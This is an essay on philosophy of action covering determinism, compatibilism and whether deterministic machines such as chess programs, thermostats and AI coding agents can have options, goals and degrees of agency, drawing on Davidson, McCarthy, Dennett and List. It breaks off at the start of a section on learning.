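# Degrees of agency and whether deterministic machines can be agents

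## Agents, determinism and the two questions

An agent is a thing that can act, and agency is that ability or its exercise. People are the obvious agents. A woman acts when she picks up a cup of coffee, whereas her heartbeat merely happens in her. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could act if its earlier states settle everything it will do, and about whether some agents are more fully agents than others.

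The word "agent" also has a looser use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that any two things in causal contact can be said to act on each other, and in that sense agents are nearly everywhere. Fire, for example, acts on the log it burns. But as the encyclopedia's *Action* contrasts them, a cat that stalks a bird acts in a sense that fire does not. The cat's sense is the one that matters here, and most of the difficulty is in saying what the cat has that the fire lacks.

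### The causal theory of action

The most widely held answer starts from people who act for reasons. Its modern form comes from a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber. We explain the trip by a desire (Larry wants a haircut) and a belief (Gus will give him one), which together show why going made sense to Larry. Davidson added that the desire and belief also cause the trip. He argued from the fact that people have reasons they don't act on. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. That desire and belief would make just as much sense of the trip, yet they may have had nothing to do with why he went. Davidson thought the only possible difference was that the first pair caused the trip and the second didn't. Some opponents explain actions by their goals and deny that such explanations are causal. They can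 reply that Larry went for the haircut if he would have gone without the prospect of soda but not without the prospect of a haircut.

Later writers added intentions to the causal theory of action. A man may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, yet stay at home for a year. Michael Bratman argued that he moves when he forms the intention to go. On the resulting theory, roughly, a piece of behaviour is an intentional action if and only if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The theory also covers unintentional actions. If you flip a switch to light a room and so alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is something you did unintentionally. On Davidson's view, it counts as your action because the alerting and the flipping are one event, and you flipped the switch on purpose. An agent is then a thing organised so that mental states of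 this sort would cause the movements that suit them.

The theory requires Larry's desire and belief to cause his trip to the barber, but it doesn't restrict what caused the desire and belief. A chain of events, each determining the next, might have begun long before his birth and ended at the barber's door. The trip would still be an action as long as his wish for a haircut was among the last links and caused the trip in the right way. A determinist can therefore accept the theory unchanged. So can someone who thinks that machines have beliefs and desires, although it is far from certain that they do.

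Nobody has given a generally accepted account of what "in the right way" means. Davidson himself supplied the standard example of the problem. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement they would justify, but he has not acted, because his grip loosened from nerves. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

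Philosophers have proposed several repairs to the causal theory. Alfred Mele requires that the intention be the proximate cause of the action, with no fit of nerves in between. Others require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope had been sticky, a man letting go intentionally would have moved his fingers differently, but the climber would not have. Harry Frankfurt shifted attention from what comes before a movement to what guides it while it is happening. Davidson doubted that any formula would work, and Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends that philosophers stop trying to repair the theory and base the account of action on control instead. Indeterminism is not part of any of these proposals. Sensitivity and guidance are matters of feedback, and a deterministic machine can have feedback. The problem of deviance may well defeat the causal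 theory as a definition of action, but it is not by itself a reason to think that action requires indeterminism.

### What determinism is

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* has a compact way of putting it. Let P be a proposition that describes the whole universe at some past moment, say 100 million years ago, and let L state all the laws of nature. Then determinism is true if and only if, for every truth F about what happens after that moment,

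(P ∧ L) entails F.

"Entails" here has its logical meaning, which is that there is no possible world where P and L are both true and F is false. If two worlds have the same laws and match completely at one moment, they will match at every later moment.

P has to cover everything because influences can come from far away. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Mary stays out a little longer one night because a bright blue star catches her eye. A month earlier, that starlight had not yet reached the solar system, so even a complete description of the solar system at that time would not have entailed what she did.

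Determinism is sometimes confused with fatalism and with predictability. Fatalism is the claim that certain things will happen whatever anyone does, but in a deterministic world what happens may depend very much on what people do. For example, if Mary had not looked up, she would have gone in. A deterministic world may also be unpredictable. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow so quickly that no observer inside the world could work out the result in time, even if the laws allow only one result.

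Steward (2021), in *What Is Determinism?*, objects that the standard definition misses what troubles people. They worry that the past forces the future, but entailment is a relation between statements. Steward would rather define determinism as the claim that the facts at one time causally, physically or naturally necessitate all the later ones. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, take the laws of nature to be the best short summary of everything that ever happens, and on that view P and L might entail the future without the past forcing it. The difference between the definitions matters less for machines, since anyone who believes in causes will agree that the present voltages in a circuit bring about the next ones.

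Whether determinism is true is an open question. The basic laws of physics give only probabilities on the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum theory, but they are deterministic on the many-worlds interpretation. Even if the Copenhagen interpretation is right, the randomness might average out in anything as large as a dog or a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this possibility "near determinism", and it would raise all the same worries about free will as determinism.

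A deterministic machine is a more modest affair than a deterministic world. Its present state s and its input x fix its next state s′ and its output y:

(s′, y) = f(s, x),

where f gives exactly one result for each pair of state and input. The input comes from outside, and f does not fix it, so a deterministic machine can sit quite happily in an indeterministic world. The comparison also runs the other way. If determinism is true, or nearly true, then people are in the same position as the machine: their present state, with whatever reaches them through the senses, fixes what they do next. Anyone who denies that a machine is an agent because it is deterministic must then either say the same of people or show that people are an exception.

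### Agency, free will and responsibility

Free will is more than agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) introduces it as "a significant kind of control over one's actions", and philosophers have long disputed which kind. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) traces the incompatibilist case to two thoughts. The first is that a free agent could have done something else, but nobody ever could if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. The second is that a free action must begin with the agent, but if conditions before a woman's birth were already enough to guarantee what she does today, her action does not seem to begin with her. Compatibilists mostly answer that free will does not need such alternatives or ultimate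 sources, or that the ability to do otherwise, properly understood, is compatible with determinism.

Compatibilists are in the majority among professional philosophers. PhilPapers' *Free will*, the results page for one question in a 2020 survey, shows that 59.16% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. Another 18.83% favoured libertarianism, here the view that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. A further 11.21% held that there is no free will. In the departments that allow a comparison with the 2009 survey, the compatibilist share rose from 59.08% to 62.81%.

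The survey did not ask about agency, but its answers are relevant. Exercising free will involves acting, so compatibilists must accept that there could be agents in a deterministic world. But someone could also think that determinism would abolish free will and still think that people in a deterministic world would act, for example by cooking dinner or answering letters. The share of philosophers who would allow deterministic agents is therefore probably higher than 59%, although Helen Steward notably holds that determinism would rule out all action, even a cat's. Someone who accepts that there could be deterministic agents may still deny that a machine could be one.

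Moral responsibility is a third concept. A person is morally responsible for an action, in the sense that matters most in this debate, if she deserves praise or blame for it. When a falling branch causes a car window to break, nobody blames the branch. Nobody seriously blames a cat for killing a bird either, although the cat, unlike the branch, did something.

Nearly everyone now thinks that a cat can act intentionally, but Davidson did not. He held that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, that this requires thoughts about thoughts, and that animals have no such thoughts. It follows that no cat ever acts intentionally, and on his theory it seems to follow that no cat acts at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action describes this sort of scepticism as "moribund", and the arguments against it are good. Much of what people do from habit involves no thoughts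 about thoughts. Besides, if neither infants nor our animal ancestors could act, it is hard to see what full human agency could have developed from. So a cat can have agency without moral responsibility. Whether it has free will depends on how demanding a definition one uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves free will for persons, precisely because animals too seem to choose what to do. For List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and control over the resulting actions, all of which a cat might have.

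Free will and responsibility can also be separated. John Martin Fischer argues that determinism would remove the control that free will needs but leave the weaker control that responsibility needs. Many writers now use "compatibilism" for a claim about responsibility, a change in usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns against. Here the word keeps its older meaning, as a claim about free will.

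### Five cases and two questions

Definitions of agency are easier to judge against particular things, and five will come up again and again.

- A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. It corrects for an open window, and it does nothing else.
- A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best score. In its plain form it will always play the same move from the same position with the same settings.
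- A cat stalks a bird across a garden. It creeps, waits, changes its path when the bird hops away, and gives up when a dog appears.
- An adult human can do all that the cat does, and can also weigh reasons, make a promise for next year and feel guilty about breaking it.
- An AI agent of 2026 works for hours on a software task. A language model reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and uses the results to choose its next step, with no person directing each one.

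In the last case, "agent" is the industry's word, which doesn't settle whether the system is one. On the causal theory, the question is whether the system has beliefs and desires that cause its behaviour. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or as rankings of such states. On those definitions, he finds good reason to credit many AI systems with both. Philosophers who want to know whether anything inside the system really represents a bug or a passing test will be slower to agree. Those who follow Daniel Dennett in ascribing beliefs wherever doing so predicts behaviour well will agree more readily, and may see a case for ascribing beliefs even to the thermostat.

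The first question is whether a deterministic machine can be an agent. One reason for saying no is that determinism itself excludes action. The other is that machines lack something else that action requires. People often conflate the two. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that even a bacterium is a minimal agent, because it regulates its interactions with its surroundings and keeps itself alive by its own metabolism. They concluded that artificial systems had not yet reached that level. Their objection doesn't depend on determinism, since adding a source of genuine randomness to the thermostat would not give it a metabolism.

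The second question is whether agency comes in degrees. A cat seems to be more of an agent than a thermostat, and a human more than a cat, and some accounts try to make such rankings precise. But the differences might instead be differences of kind. Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants not to want a cigarette. A creature either has such desires or has none, however clever it is in other ways.

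Answering one question does not settle the other. Suppose two chess programs run on the same laptop, one looking two moves ahead and the other twenty. Someone who counts both as agents may think the second is more of an agent, because it can still win against much better defence. Or she may think that a thing either acts or does not, and that the deeper search only makes the program better at chess. Someone who believes that determinism rules out action, and that living things are not deterministic, will count neither program as an agent but still faces the same choice about a cat and its owner. He can rank the owner higher on a single scale of agency, or he can say that both simply act and that the owner has some abilities the cat lacks.

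## How a deterministic machine can have options

Suppose a chess program moves its knight and goes on to lose, and its programmer says it could have moved its bishop. But a plain chess program always plays the same move from the same position, so it is hard to say what "could" means here.

People face the same difficulty if determinism is true, and incompatibilists conclude that without alternatives nobody acts freely. Their argument is about free will, but it seems to apply to agency too, because choosing appears to require at least two options, meaning courses of action open to the agent at the time.

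Some compatibilists reject the premise that free action requires an alternative. Dennett gave the example of Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could do no other when the authorities told him to renounce his criticism of the Church. We regard the refusal as free, and as Luther's own, even if he was unable to recant. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. That seems a natural thing to say about Luther, but it doesn't explain in what sense he could have recanted if the past and the laws of nature guaranteed that he would refuse.

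### The conditional analysis

The oldest answer goes back to David Hume. On this view, saying that a woman who had tea could have had coffee only means that she would have had coffee if she had chosen to. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis. It is compatible with determinism because, even if the actual past determined that she would choose tea, it can still be true that a different choice would have led to her having coffee.

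On this analysis, the programmer's remark is true because the program would have moved the bishop if it had scored that move higher. The analysis also distinguishes what someone can do from what they can't. The woman couldn't have flown home by flapping her arms, because she would have stayed on the ground however much she wanted to fly.

But the conditional can be true when the ability is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of the kind that Roderick Chisholm and Peter van Inwagen used against the analysis. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, unaware of this, brings home a blond Labrador puppy and a black one, and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond puppy, she would have done so, since she was physically able to. But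 she couldn't have wanted to, so it seems she couldn't have picked it up.

Software can have the same sort of bug. Imagine a chess program whose code for moving the pieces can carry out an en passant capture (a special pawn move), but whose list of candidate moves always omits it. The program would capture en passant if it chose to, but it can never choose to, and a user who complained that it can't capture en passant would be right.

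According to the encyclopedia, the conditional analysis "failed decisively". An incompatibilist will add that determinism puts everyone in Danielle's position, since no one could have wanted anything except what the past caused them to want. To resist this, a compatibilist has to find some difference between Danielle and a girl who simply prefers black puppies.

### McCarthy's robot that can but won't

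John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, approached the question as an engineer. A robot that plans must work out what it can do before it decides what it will do, so its designer needs a usable definition of "can". McCarthy (2000) took as a motto "I can, but I won't", a remark by the four-year-old Sarah McCarthy.

His definition applies to systems of interacting automata. Each automaton is a deterministic machine, and the automata send signals to one another. To find out what one automaton, p, can do, we imagine cutting the wires that carry its signals to the others and feeding in signals of our own. Then

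can(p, π, s) is true if and only if some sequence of signals on p's cut wires would take the system from situation s to a state where condition π holds.

The signals that p is actually going to send play no part in this.

McCarthy's example has three automata, each holding a number that starts at 0. At every step, the second automaton adds to its number the signal from the first plus twice the signal from the third. The first sends a 2 at the start and a 1 at each later step, while the third always sends 0. The second automaton's number therefore goes straight from 0 to 2, and since it never falls, it will never be 1. The first automaton could have made it 1 by sending a 1 at the start, since 0 + 1 + (2 × 0) = 1. The third could not have done this, because the 2 from the first would have taken the number past 1 whatever the third sent. So although every part of the system is deterministic,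 the first automaton can make the second hold a 1 but won't, and the third can't.

When we apply the definition to a person, what he can do depends largely on where we make the cut. If we cut at the joints and imagine moving the limbs as we please, we can sensibly ask whether a man could fit through a hole, but we also have to say that he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut further in, where nerve impulses reach the muscles, he can no longer jump over the building, but he can still ride a unicycle without having learned. If we cut deeper still, between his decisions and the knowledge he uses to carry them out, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. We could keep moving the cut inward until he can do only what he actually does. McCarthy saw no point in that last notion of "can", and he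 didn't think any one of the others was best. People use different ones for different purposes, sometimes in the same sentence.

This flexibility is useful, but it means the definition doesn't settle whether Danielle can pick up the blond puppy. She can if we cut at her arms, but not if we cut somewhere behind her wants.

McCarthy argued that a machine needs something like his definition in order to decide what to do. While a program is still deciding, it can't consider only the action it will take, because it has not yet computed which action that is. So it should treat as possible any result that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

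McCarthy also held that free will comes in degrees. A car has none, a chess program has a little and a human has a lot. They differ in how much they can bring about and in what they know about their own choices. A typical chess program goes through the legal moves one at a time and compares only their scores. A human player can also think about the set of moves as a whole, and may try to leave an opponent "cramped", with few moves that aren't disastrous. A robot that could think about its own options this way might notice that it had too few today and arrange to have more tomorrow. McCarthy used "free will" to mean having choices and knowing about them, and he set questions of blame aside. He remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, but not the sort of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics.

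### Considering alternatives

One drawback of defining "can" by cutting wires is that even very simple devices have options. A thermostat can switch on the heating in a warm room, since some signal would do it, but nobody would say that the thermostat considered this and decided against it. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, added a condition on the system's internal process. The system must work out what would follow from each of several actions and then take the one whose result it prefers.

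His illustration is a man called greedy John, who has two actions available in situation S0. A1 would leave him with $2 million and A2 with $1 million. Writing Result(A1, S0) for the situation that would follow if he did A1, his rule is:

If John prefers Result(A1, S0) to Result(A2, S0), he does A1. Otherwise he does A2.

John prefers more money to less, so he was certain to do A1. But to decide, he had to use a theory that covers both actions and doesn't specify which one occurs. McCarthy calls this a nondeterministic theory, and a deterministic process can use it to choose an action.

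On this account, two machines can behave identically even though only one has free will. A typical program for noughts and crosses looks ahead at the results of its moves. If someone replaced it with a table that lists the right reply to every position, no opponent would notice, but the machine would no longer consider different moves. Ken Thompson built tables of this kind for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. The full game has far too many positions for such a table, so chess programs have to look ahead.

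McCarthy suspected that hardly any animals pass this test. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly doesn't first compare catching it with letting it go. He proposed an experiment for apes in which a lever pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize then bounces down through six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The baffles can be set in 64 ways. An ape that trained on 32 of these settings and could then manage the other 32 without further trial and error would probably be predicting the bounces. The cat in the garden may well fail such a test, but it would be odd to conclude that the cat doesn't act. McCarthy's condition is more plausible as an account of choosing between options than of acting.

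This definition also has to be combined with the earlier one, because a system can consider something that it is unable to do. A chess robot with a jammed arm may consider a move to the far side of the board. The most sensible combination defines an option as something that the system considers and that would happen if it sent the right signals. The jammed robot doesn't have the option of moving to the far side, and the program with the en passant bug doesn't have the option of capturing en passant. Danielle's case is harder. She might look at both puppies, think about each and take the black one, and so far that is just what greedy John does with his two sums of money.

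### Taylor and Dennett on what could have happened

We have to look beyond the one occasion to distinguish her from John. The philosopher J. L. Austin once described missing a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in conditions "as they precisely were". *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (Taylor and Dennett, 2010), a revision of a 2002 paper, analyses such remarks in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways that things might have gone. "Austin could have holed the putt" is true if he holes it in at least one world in some set X, so its truth depends on which worlds X contains.

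If X is very wide, it will include worlds where Austin took lessons for years, so even a hopeless golfer could have holed the putt. If X contains only worlds that match ours exactly up to the moment of the stroke, and determinism is true, then he misses in all of them. Incompatibilists think this narrow reading is the one that matters. Taylor and Dennett think X should contain worlds that are very similar to ours but not identical. They find support in Austin's next sentence, where he says that further experiments may confirm that he could have done it. *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2010), a commentary on the paper, points out that further experiments would be irrelevant on the narrow reading. Austin can putt again from the same spot, but the wind and the grass will never be exactly as they were.

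Taylor and Dennett's main example is a computer on which two chess programs play each other repeatedly. The games vary because the programs sometimes use pseudo-random numbers, which the computer calculates deterministically from a starting number. If someone restarted the computer, they write, "exactly the same variegated series of games would spin out" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*).

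Suppose one of the programs fails to castle in the twelfth game and loses. However often we restart the computer, it will fail to castle in that game. But it castles in the seventh and thirty-first games, from much the same position. A program whose author forgot to include castling never castles in any game, with any starting number. A programmer deciding whether to fix the code needs to know which kind of program she has. On the narrow reading, the two programs don't differ in this respect, because neither could have castled in game twelve.

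The same test works for Danielle, who would still not pick up a blond puppy on another day, with other puppies. A girl who merely prefers black Labradors would take the blond puppy if the black one looked ill, or if her brother had already claimed it. Both girls pick up the black puppy on the birthday, and if determinism is true, both were bound to. The conditional analysis missed that only Danielle would avoid the blond puppy in all similar cases.

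A deterministic machine could collect evidence of its own abilities. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Hadley describes an agent that values independence and responds to challenges, such as the thought that it always does the same thing, by doing something else. If the agent sets itself such challenges, it builds up a record of having done otherwise. Hadley thinks this could explain why humans are convinced that they can do otherwise, and that someone could in principle build a computer with the same property. The record would be good evidence that the agent can do different things in similar circumstances, but no evidence that it could have done something different in identical ones.

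An incompatibilist will say that only the identical case counts, because Austin was in this world and not a similar one. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that if two different futures could follow from exactly the same conditions, Austin's skill, character and effort would be the same in both, so nothing about him would make the difference between them. It is then unclear why anyone should want this kind of possibility. This argument is about the value of that possibility, and it doesn't show that the narrow reading is confused.

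Taylor and Dennett tried to refute the consequence argument, according to which our actions follow from the distant past and the laws of nature, and since neither is up to us, our actions aren't either. They claimed that the argument relies on an invalid rule of inference. Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor's alleged refutation of the Consequence Argument*, shows that their criticism doesn't work against a better and more standard version, so they haven't ruled out the narrow sense of "could". But they have established that there is another sense, which programmers and golfers use all the time, and that a deterministic machine can have options in that sense. They admit that this sense is vague, since they have no exact rule for how similar the worlds in X must be.

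### List's levels argument

As *No Easy Compatibilism* explains, compatibilists who say that we can do otherwise have usually had to give up the idea that the past is fixed or the idea that the laws are. They must say that if Luther had recanted, either the past or the laws would have been different, and many philosophers find that too much to accept. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, Christian List (2011) argues that an agent in a deterministic world can face a future that is really open, and not merely one that would have been different if she had chosen differently. He says the future is open at the level of description that includes agents.

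A small example shows how a deterministic machine could have options. The machine has eight microstates, numbered 1 to 8, and a deterministic rule that takes 1 to 5, 2 to 6, 3 to 7 and 4 to 8. States 5 to 8 end the run. A coarser description groups the microstates into three states: "at the junction" (1 to 4), "left" (5 and 6) and "right" (7 and 8).

| Microstate now | Macrostate now | Next microstate | Next macrostate |
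|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at the junction | 5 | left |
| 2 | at the junction | 6 | left |
| 3 | at the junction | 7 | right |
| 4 | at the junction | 8 | right |

Each microstate has exactly one successor. But the macrostate "at the junction" has two, because some of the microstates that realise it lead left and others lead right. In symbols, let f be the rule and let g(m) be the macrostate to which microstate m belongs. The possible successors of a macrostate M are then

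Next(M) = { g(f(m)) : m is in M },

and Next(at the junction) = {left, right}. The machine is deterministic at the micro-level and indeterministic at the macro-level, and there is no contradiction in this, because "possible" means something different in each case. At the micro-level it means possible given the microstate, and at the macro-level it means possible given the macrostate.

List thinks that people can have options even if their brains are deterministic. A woman deciding between tea and coffee has certain beliefs and desires, which her brain could realise in an enormous number of ways. Some of those brain states might lead to tea and others to coffee. If so, both are possible for her, given her state as an agent and her surroundings.

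The result depends on how we group the microstates. If we had instead grouped states 1 and 2 as "leaning left" and states 3 and 4 as "leaning right", each macrostate would have only one successor, and the openness would disappear. List therefore needs a reason to prefer one grouping over another, and he finds it in how we explain behaviour. When political scientists explain why people vote as they do, they assume that voters have several parties to choose from, compare them, and pick one based on their preferences. Such explanations make no sense unless the voters have options. Since our best theories of human behaviour have this form, List concludes that we should treat the options as real. He applies the same reasoning to any AI system whose behaviour we can best explain in this way.

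On his view, free will requires intentional agency and control as well as openness. List and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, add that the agent must endorse what she does intentionally, rather than have an indeterministic process pick it for her.

### Is the openness only ignorance?

Someone who knew the machine was in state 2 would know it was about to go left, so perhaps the junction looks open only to people who don't know the microstate. Hadley describes a clockwork figure that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, and then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. Inside a closed box, one wheel moves the drinking lever at every coin and another moves it at every seventh. An observer will struggle to guess what the figure will do next, while the engineer who built it can predict every cup, but nobody thinks that closing the box gave the figure the option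 of not drinking.

McCarthy made a similar point about chess programs. Superhuman Martians could compute a program's move from the state of its electronics, but a human opponent may rule out the obviously bad moves and still not know which of two others the program will play. McCarthy describes the opponent's model as a nondeterministic approximation to the deterministic system, which makes the fact that both moves remain open sound like a defect in the model.

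List can reply that his definition doesn't mention anybody's knowledge. "At the junction" has two successors whatever anyone knows, and even a Martian who tracked every microstate would have to agree. This seems correct, because facts about groups of states are as objective as facts about single states. The temperature of a gas, for example, is real even for someone who knows where every molecule is.

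But the machine at the junction is also in state 2, and it is fair to ask why we should ignore that. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model that contains both levels and most of List's assumptions, and shows that adding determinism at the physical level makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agential level too. In the eight-state example, if states 1 to 4 are equally likely, the probability of going right from the junction is 1/2. Given the microstate as well, the probability is always either 0, as in state 2, or 1, as in state 3. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* also uses an example called the atomic slit case to argue that physical information bears on what is possible for an agent.

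List replies that such arguments mix levels that we should keep apart. Yet we mix them all the time. If we inspect the hardware of a robot at a junction and find that a burnt-out motor prevents it from turning right, we stop counting that turn among its options. A defender of List could reply that the broken robot would fail to turn right from any of the junction's microstates, whereas the difference between states 2 and 3 is ordinary variation inside a working machine. I think that is a good reply, but it is very close to what Taylor and Dennett would say. "At the junction" now picks out their set X, as the worlds where the machine is in that macrostate. List has supplied a principle for choosing X, which they lacked, but it is much less clear that he has supplied a stronger kind of possibility.

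### Does the weather have options?

Forecasters describe a storm by its pressure, wind speed and position. Countless arrangements of air molecules fit any such description, and some will take the storm north while others will take it south. The storm's future is therefore open in the same sense as the little machine's, even though storms don't make choices.

List accepts the point about openness and says that a change of level can turn determinism into indeterminism in any kind of system. But alternative futures count as options only if they belong to an agent. The storm is not an agent, because explaining its path as a choice between north and south, based on what it believes and wants, would add nothing to the meteorology.

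This does deal with the storm, but it weakens the argument. If the storm and the voter both have open futures but only the voter has options, then the voter has options mostly because of whatever makes the voter an agent. McCarthy's account of considering alternatives is more informative here than List's. Nothing in a storm works out what would happen if it went north, compares that with going south, and moves accordingly.

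### The chess program's own state

Another objection applies to computers in particular. The machine was open at the macro-level because its microstates led to different macrostates. Suppose we change the rule so that 1 and 3 both go to 5, and 2 and 4 both go to 6. The machine still has four ways of being at the junction, but all of them now lead left, so coarse-graining no longer makes it open at the macro-level.

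Digital computers are like the altered machine, because engineers carefully design them so that small differences in voltage don't affect what a program does. At the level of software, we can describe the state of a plain chess program by the position on the board, the function that scores positions and the depth of the search. That description leaves out nearly everything about the electronics but still determines the move.

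List concedes something close to this. He says we can describe a chess computer as a system whose states are board positions, with a rule that takes each position to exactly one other. This description seems to explain the moves just as well without mentioning choice, so he thinks we would be over-interpreting the computer if we credited it with free will. He says the same of the thermostat. He would accept that a system's choices are real if the system were too complex to explain this way in practice.

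One could defend the claim that the chess program has options by describing it even more coarsely, but it is hard to argue that this would explain the program better than the detailed software description, which is available and exact. The coarser description is the one a human opponent uses: the program is trying to win, and both the knight move and the bishop move look promising. Many scoring functions would fit that description, and some would favour the bishop.

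A more promising defence starts from a doubt that List raises in a footnote. The rule that takes each board to the next may be impossible to state without mentioning the scoring function, in which case stating it still involves talk of choice. For full-length chess this looks right. There are too many positions to write the rule out as a table. The practical way to state it is that the program examines the legal moves, scores what they lead to and plays the best, which describes something choosing between alternatives. McCarthy, who thought that chess programs have a little free will, would have agreed.

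The AI agents of 2026 make the disagreement more pressing. The software-level state of an agent's language model includes its weights, the text so far and, if it samples words at random, the state of its pseudo-random number generator. In a deterministic implementation, these determine the next word. But a list of billions of weights would not help an engineer understand why the agent opened one file and not another. She will say that the agent was looking for the bug and expected to find it in that file. By List's test, her need for this kind of explanation counts in favour of saying that the agent had a choice.

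If someone invented a tool that made the low-level explanation easy, it would be strange for the agent to lose its options, since nothing about the agent would have changed. List can avoid this result because he allows that a successful explanation may be evidence of a capacity without being what the capacity consists in, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The system must then contain something that the explanation is evidence of. The best candidate is a process that represents several courses of action, works out their consequences and selects one, and that does select the others when circumstances are slightly different. A chess program, unlike a thermostat, contains such a process. So the programmer was right that her program could have moved its bishop, provided she meant that it had such a process and was not denying that it was bound to move the knight.

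## How a deterministic machine can have goals and control

A process that compares several moves needs a standard for comparing them. The chess program has a scoring function, and its programmer would say that it wants to win. Whether that is literally true depends on what it takes for a machine to want something. For the program to be an agent, its wants must also control what it does. Even if they do, someone may object that these wants are really the programmer's, since she put them there.

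### The intentional stance

Dennett's account of goals starts from prediction. In principle, we could predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in its circuits, much as we predict the path of a falling stone. Dennett calls this the physical stance. The program's human opponent finds it easier to assume that the program wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will do what makes sense given both, so she expects to lose any queen she leaves undefended. She is taking the intentional stance, which means predicting the program by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is, by definition, an intentional system.

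On this view, it doesn't matter that the program's parts are mindless and deterministic. If mindless parts ruled out goals, people would have no goals either. Dennett remarks, in a passage that List quotes, that a person is made of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless "micro-robot".

Describing something as having goals doesn't always help us predict what it will do. We could say that a rock rolling down a hill wants to reach the bottom, but this would predict its path no better than the law of gravity does, and it would mislead us if the rock came to rest in a ditch. It is harder to say whether a thermostat has goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes both examples from Dennett, considers what principle would settle whether either is an agent, and argues that the answer depends on the frame of reference.

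Many people object to Dennett's definition because it seems to make a system's goals depend on the observer. List therefore treats the success of explaining a system's behavior by goals only as evidence that it has them, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists. On this realist version, we could be wrong to attribute a goal to a system that behaves for a while as though it had one but has nothing of the kind inside it.

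If we look inside a language model for signs of agency, the most likely candidates are internal states that represent how things are. Sceptics call language models "stochastic parrots" and point out that they may give inconsistent answers to different users. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann that although training only rewards a model for predicting text, beliefs about the world might be very useful for doing that. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode coordinates in space and time. These findings are better evidence of beliefs, or something like them, than of desires, because a system can represent where a place is without wanting to go there.

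In *Representation and Agency*, Shea says that realists must also explain how an agent's goals fit together. The problem hardly arises for followers of Dennett, since behaviour that made no sense overall would give them no pattern to predict from. But a machine could represent each of two goals perfectly well and still keep undoing, in pursuit of one, what it had just done in pursuit of the other. Shea's human example is a guest at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' respect. He will achieve neither unless he has some fairly stable way of weighing the two. Shea therefore thinks that realists should count such mechanisms for weighing goals as part of what makes a system an agent.

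### Does agency depend on who is explaining?

The intentional stance can be applied to almost anything that regulates itself. We can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold, "desires" a warmer one and "chooses" to switch on the heating. But List ascribes choice only where doing so explains a system better than the alternatives. Without this condition, thermostats and chess programs would have free will on his account, which strikes most people as absurd. The condition excludes both, but it includes people and could include very complex AI systems.

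But which explanation is better can depend on what a person knows. For a seventeenth-century visitor who has never seen an electrical device, the best available explanation of the warm room may well be that something in the box on the wall wants it warm. It would be odd to conclude that the thermostat is an agent only until somebody shows her how it works.

Agency need not be relative to an explainer, because an intentional explanation can capture facts that hold whoever gives it. Someone who traced every voltage as the chess program ran could predict that it would take the queen with its bishop, but might not notice that it would have used its rook if the bishop had been pinned, or that a rival program with entirely different code would also have taken the queen. The goal of winning gives a single explanation for these facts, which are facts even for someone who could work out each of them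 separately. Attributing a goal to the thermostat explains much less, because the thermostat has only one way of warming the room and uses it whenever the room is cold.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes a test of agency that doesn't refer to anyone explaining the system's behavior. An agent acts for reasons, so it would act differently if it "knew" that the world worked differently. If an electrician mistakenly connects the thermostat to an air conditioner, the thermostat will turn it on when the room is cold and leave it on as the room gets colder, because only the thermostat's designer knew what the signal was for. But if we edit the rules stored in the chess program so that pawns can also capture backwards, the program will immediately start guarding against such captures, because it works out its moves from the rules. By this test, the chess program has a better claim to agency than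 List allows.

### Learning what an action is good for

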